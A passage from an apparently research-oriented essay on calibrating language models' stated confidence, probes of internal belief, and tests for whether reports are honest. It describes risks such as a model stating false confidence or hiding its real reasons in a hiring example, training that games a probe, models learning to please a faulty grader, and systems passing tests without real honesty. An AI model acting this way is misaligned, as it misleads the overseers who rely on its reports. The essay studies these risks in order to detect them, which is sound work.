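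The case for waiting is strongest when people want to use stated confidence to oversee a model. Suppose a model states 95% confidence that code it wrote is safe, but its internal state indicates a serious flaw. A model that is well calibrated on checked questions could still do this with code that nobody can check. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that interviews job applicants and justifies its recommendations. It might use race or gender in a problematic way while giving entirely different reasons, and people would need to look inside it to find out.

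An automated system can't reduce the gap between belief and report until someone defines that gap as a number. The obvious choice is the difference between the stated confidence and a probe's estimate. For the forecaster that states 93% while the probe gives 70%, training could close the gap by lowering the stated number to 70% or by changing the activations until the probe gives 93%. Both would earn a perfect score, but the second would make the probe unreliable.

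A developer could prevent this by refitting the probe to outcomes after every round of training. Each refit would bring the probe's estimate back to the model's actual success rate, so closing the gap would amount to an indirect form of ordinary calibration training. Developers could use either version for months without learning whether the probe measures a belief.

Training a model to state the probe's estimate could also destroy evidence of what the model had been reporting before, because its stated confidence would then match the probe's estimate regardless. This is a reason to keep a copy of the original model and some test questions not used in training, but it doesn't justify postponing all training.

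The arguments for waiting therefore apply mostly to what developers claim. A developer can train a model with a proper score today and describe it as calibrated on the kinds of questions it was tested on. But to call it honest about its beliefs, the developer needs evidence that the training reward doesn't provide.

### A partial standard

Researchers could take a middle position and agree on what test results would count as evidence of belief without settling what belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards suit this purpose because a state can meet them to different degrees and they allow for better measuring methods in future. They also leave some questions open, such as how a model's beliefs should change over time.

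For calibration training, a partial standard could start with an internal state from which a probe can predict whether the model's answers are right, including on subjects left out when fitting the probe. The probe's estimates should stay roughly the same when someone rewords the question, and its estimates for incompatible answers should add up to no more than 1. A researcher would then change the state directly and see what else changes. Suppose the researcher lowers the probe's estimate from 80% to 50% this way, and the model's stated confidence drops from 80% to 78% before training but from 80% to 55% after it. That would show that training had made the stated confidence depend much more on this state.

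The same change should also affect other behaviour. If the model becomes more likely to abstain or to look for more evidence, the state affects more than the number in the confidence field. Interpretivists would count this as evidence of belief too. So could Eriksson and Hájek, since we can have evidence that a primitive concept applies without defining it. De Finetti's followers would probably see no need for the test, but they could accept its result as a fact about how the model produces its reports.

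Another test could use questions with known errors in the answer key. If the model gives the true answer with high confidence, its stated confidence seems to track the truth. If it states high confidence only in the key's answer, it may have learned to predict what the grader will mark correct. A proper score calculated from a faulty key rewards the second behaviour, so the developer would have to keep these questions out of training.

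Because a program could run all of these tests, an automated system could learn to pass them without producing the property they are meant to detect. Developers can reduce this risk by withholding some tests from the system and changing them regularly. Even then, a state could pass every test but represent only something close to belief, such as what most written sources say.

Researchers can also apply a partial standard to part of the war question. They could check whether the model's probabilities for war and no war add up to 1, and whether changing the relevant internal state changes both the stated number and the model's other answers about 1914. Passing both checks would support the claim that the model states what it believes, but it would not show that the belief is accurate, because there is no outcome to compare it with.
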